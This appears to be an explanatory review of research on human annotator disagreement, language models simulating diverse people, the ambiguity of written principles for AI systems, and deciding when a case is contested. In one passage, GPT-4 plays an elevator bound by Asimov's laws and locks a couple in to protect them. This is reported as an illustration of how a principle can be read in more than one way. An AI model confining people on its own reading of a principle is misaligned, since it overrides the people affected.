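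People's changes of mind may also follow a pattern. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) studied an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments, gave each segment one of seven labels for its role in the story, and repeated the task months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. Most of the roles appeared in both readings but began one step earlier or later. The correction that Gordon and colleagues use treats each changed answer as a separate lapse, so it would misdescribe this reader, who seems to have shifted a whole interpretation at once. The evidence comes from only one person, but it suggests that a model of an individual might need to represent several readings and how the labels within each fit together.

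When someone's view is stable, a model can still predict it for a new case only if it has that person's answers to other cases and the person generalizes in a similar way across them. The adults who learned about Zebon and blickets were only modestly consistent in how they generalized. A model could have a great deal of data about such a person and still predict their answers about the pups correctly little more than 60% of the time, even if the person would give the same answer every time. If the person has no settled answer, a model can predict only the chance that they say yes.

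Language models could in principle stand in for many different people. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tested this in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* with ten open models. They arranged the models in five pairs. One model in each pair had undergone preference training, which rewards the responses that people or other AI systems prefer, and the other had undergone less or none. The researchers simulated 150 people with each model and asked each simulated person twice which color goes with each of 199 words. They then compared how much answers varied within one person and between people. If the two amounts are equal, everyone may be drawing on the same associations. Real people's answers vary more between people than within one person, by an average of 15.8 on the researchers' scale, and no model came close to that gap.

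Murthy and colleagues also gave the models the task in which people judged whether a chicken or a whale is more like a penguin. Among real people, the estimated probability that a population has more than one concept for a word was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Only a few models reached these levels, and none of them had preference training, which generally reduced diversity on both tasks. Irrelevant or scrambled text at the start of the prompt added more variety than a description of a person's age, job and hometown. That variety wouldn't help a model match real individuals, because it is unrelated to what makes people differ. All ten models had about 7 billion parameters and are now old, so these results may not hold for today's much larger ones.

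### Noise to average away, or information to keep

Researchers have long treated disagreement between annotators as noise, and some of it clearly is. About 40% of the people who tried to work on ChaosNLI's two inference tests failed an entry test of five easy items, and keeping their answers would have made the proportions worse.

Some tools go further and reduce an annotator's influence for disagreeing with others. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes one that combines each annotator's agreement with themselves and with others into a reliability score, which can be used as a weight when merging labels. Suppose the 60–40 group holds fixed views and splits the same way on every item. Everyone agrees with themselves 100% of the time, but people in the majority agree with others 60% of the time and people in the minority 40%. If both kinds of agreement count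 equally, the scores are 0.8 and 0.7, and the weighted share of yes rises from 60% to 63%. If only agreement with others counts, it rises to 69%. People in the minority lose influence because there are fewer of them, even though none of them was careless.

Singh and colleagues, by contrast, argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the proportions of their answers are the correct target rather than a noisy estimate of one. This suits the group with fixed views, where the 40% who say no hold that opinion. In the random group, 40% also say no, but nobody holds that opinion, so a model that reported a dissenting minority would be wrong. Neither position can therefore be right for every dataset.

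Besides asking people again, researchers can compare how well the same people agree on different questions. The raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* agreed much more about whether responses were similar in form (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61) than about whether they were similar in meaning (0.33). Carelessness should have lowered both figures, so the low one for meaning probably has more to do with the question. It also overstates the disagreement, because two raters' scores for meaning were within one point of each other on a five-point scale 81.5% of the time.

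Agreement varies even more across concepts. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from earlier studies, including those in the next table. All are on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether a forum post discloses something personal | 0.88 |
| Whether a television scene is a parody | 0.82 |
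| Whom a dark joke targets | 0.72 |
| How strongly a headline works as clickbait | 0.21 |
| Whether a joke's premise is original | 0.19 |
| How funny something is | 0.12 |

Spangher and colleagues compared these with a test of whether one language model can convey a concept to another. One model labels texts according to an instruction, and the other must work out the instruction from the labels. For 65 of 1,270 concepts, the researchers concluded that larger models of the same kind would not fully succeed. They found human studies of 37 of these, and people agreed at least moderately on 28. Of the concepts that models could convey, or probably could if they were larger, 679 had human studies, and people agreed poorly on 53% of those. The comparison is rough because the human studies used different texts and annotators, but it is still a good reason not to infer from models' agreement on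 a concept such as "funny" that people agree on it too.

### Verdicts, and principles written for AI systems

A model could instead be trained to match the verdict that people would reach after discussion. The training data would have to record these verdicts, preferably from several groups that discussed the same case separately. If the groups reach opposite verdicts, there is no single verdict to match unless people accept some body's authority to choose one. For example, before the astronomers voted on Pluto in August 2006, a model could at most have predicted the vote, but afterwards there was a ruling to match, even though some people thought it was wrong.

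The need for such rulings comes up in training AI systems. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced, a model judges responses by written principles, and its judgments become training data for the system. Under one early principle, the model should prefer the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run". He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a principle like this allows several reasonable readings. To illustrate this, they had GPT-4 play an elevator bound by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. When told that a deadly virus was spreading and everyone had to stay put, it locked a couple in to protect them. Later, under the same law, it let them go on the grounds that keeping them there might do more harm.

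*Mind the Gap* (2026) makes the related point that gaps and conflicts in such principles leave annotators and training algorithms with substantial discretion, so whoever labels the examples in effect decides what the principles mean.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, measured how far readings of a specification differ. They generated requests that force a choice between two values, such as doing what a user asks and giving sound business advice. Three AI models from different companies then judged whether responses complied with OpenAI's published specification for its models. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 48% expected by chance (kappa = 0.42). Zhang and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different readings of the specification's wording.

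The researchers also compared cases where five OpenAI models responded similarly with cases where their responses differed widely. By majority vote, the judges found fault with all five responses in 0.7% of the first set and 9.7% of the second. The researchers take this as a sign that the specification itself contains conflicts or gaps, because at least one of five such varied responses should usually have complied. The requests were meant to be difficult, so these rates don't apply to ordinary ones. The judges were also AI models, and human judges might disagree about other passages.

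Legal systems have ways to limit such differences. He and colleagues describe how legislatures and agencies rewrite unclear rules, courts follow earlier rulings, and judges use shared principles of interpretation. They tried two similar measures on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations: rewriting rules that a panel of models interpreted differently, and telling the panel how to interpret them. Both made the panel's judgments more consistent. But people may not accept a rule even if it is perfectly clear, so the panel's consistency doesn't show that they would consent to it.

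*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that principles, like other rules, can't determine how they should be interpreted. It proposes adding human decisions on particular cases, from varied settings and cultures, to show what each principle means. Much like legal precedents, these decisions would settle similar cases, but a really new case could resemble two precedents with opposite outcomes. The people making the decisions would also need to know whether to give their own opinion or the one they expect others to give, since people may answer differently when they have to coordinate.

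### Answering, asking or leaving the case open

Suppose that a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and asking a person carries a penalty of *c*. If the model classifies the pups as dire wolves, it will be wrong for 40% of people, for an average penalty of 0.4. Asking is better if *c* is below 0.4, provided the reply is useful. It is useful if people have fixed views, because the user would give the same reply next week. In the random group, a reply doesn't reflect a lasting view, and almost half of the users would answer differently the next time. The model would then do better to report that people have no settled answer. If the task can't go on without one, the model could ask someone to make a decision and then keep to that decision, without presenting it as what people thought all along.

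Asking the user is most natural when the concept is part of that user's own request. In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025) imagine someone who wants a poster to be more visually appealing for a five-year-old. A system might add bright colors and cartoons when the person wanted fewer words and bolder shapes. Both readings are reasonable, and a survey of what most people mean by the phrase would not reveal which one this person wants. They propose that the system show which features it has associated with the phrase, so that the user can correct the reading instead of repeatedly rejecting posters. They have not tested whether this saves users effort.

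A system that makes decisions affecting many people needs some sign that a case is contested. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, looked for one in disagreement among five copies of a language model, each told to take a different perspective, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. The copies decided whether to keep or remove each of 600 online posts and gave their reasons. The researchers compared the results with the level of disagreement among human annotators about the same posts, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

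| The copies' reasons | The copies' decisions | Posts | Human disagreement | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Mostly the same | 118 | 0.35 | Decide, and keep the various reasons |
| Similar | Mostly the same | 24 | 0.64 | Decide |
| Different | Divided | 382 | 0.75 | Look for more context |
| Similar | Divided | 76 | 0.78 | Ask people |

People disagreed more about posts that divided the copies. But they also disagreed a good deal about the 24 posts in the second row, which the system would decide automatically. The method caught 85% of the highly contested posts, but only 40% of the posts it flagged were highly contested, compared with 33% for flagging at random. Wawer and Chudziak call the check preliminary. Because the five copies of the model have the same training, they may all miss a reading that occurs to many people.

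That risk is greater for novel cases. In the two 2026 image studies, classifiers did no better than chance at predicting people's choices on images designed to divide opinion, and most vision-language models kept applying new names after people had stopped. The probability a model gives for a new kind of case is therefore only a guess until someone compares it with human answers.
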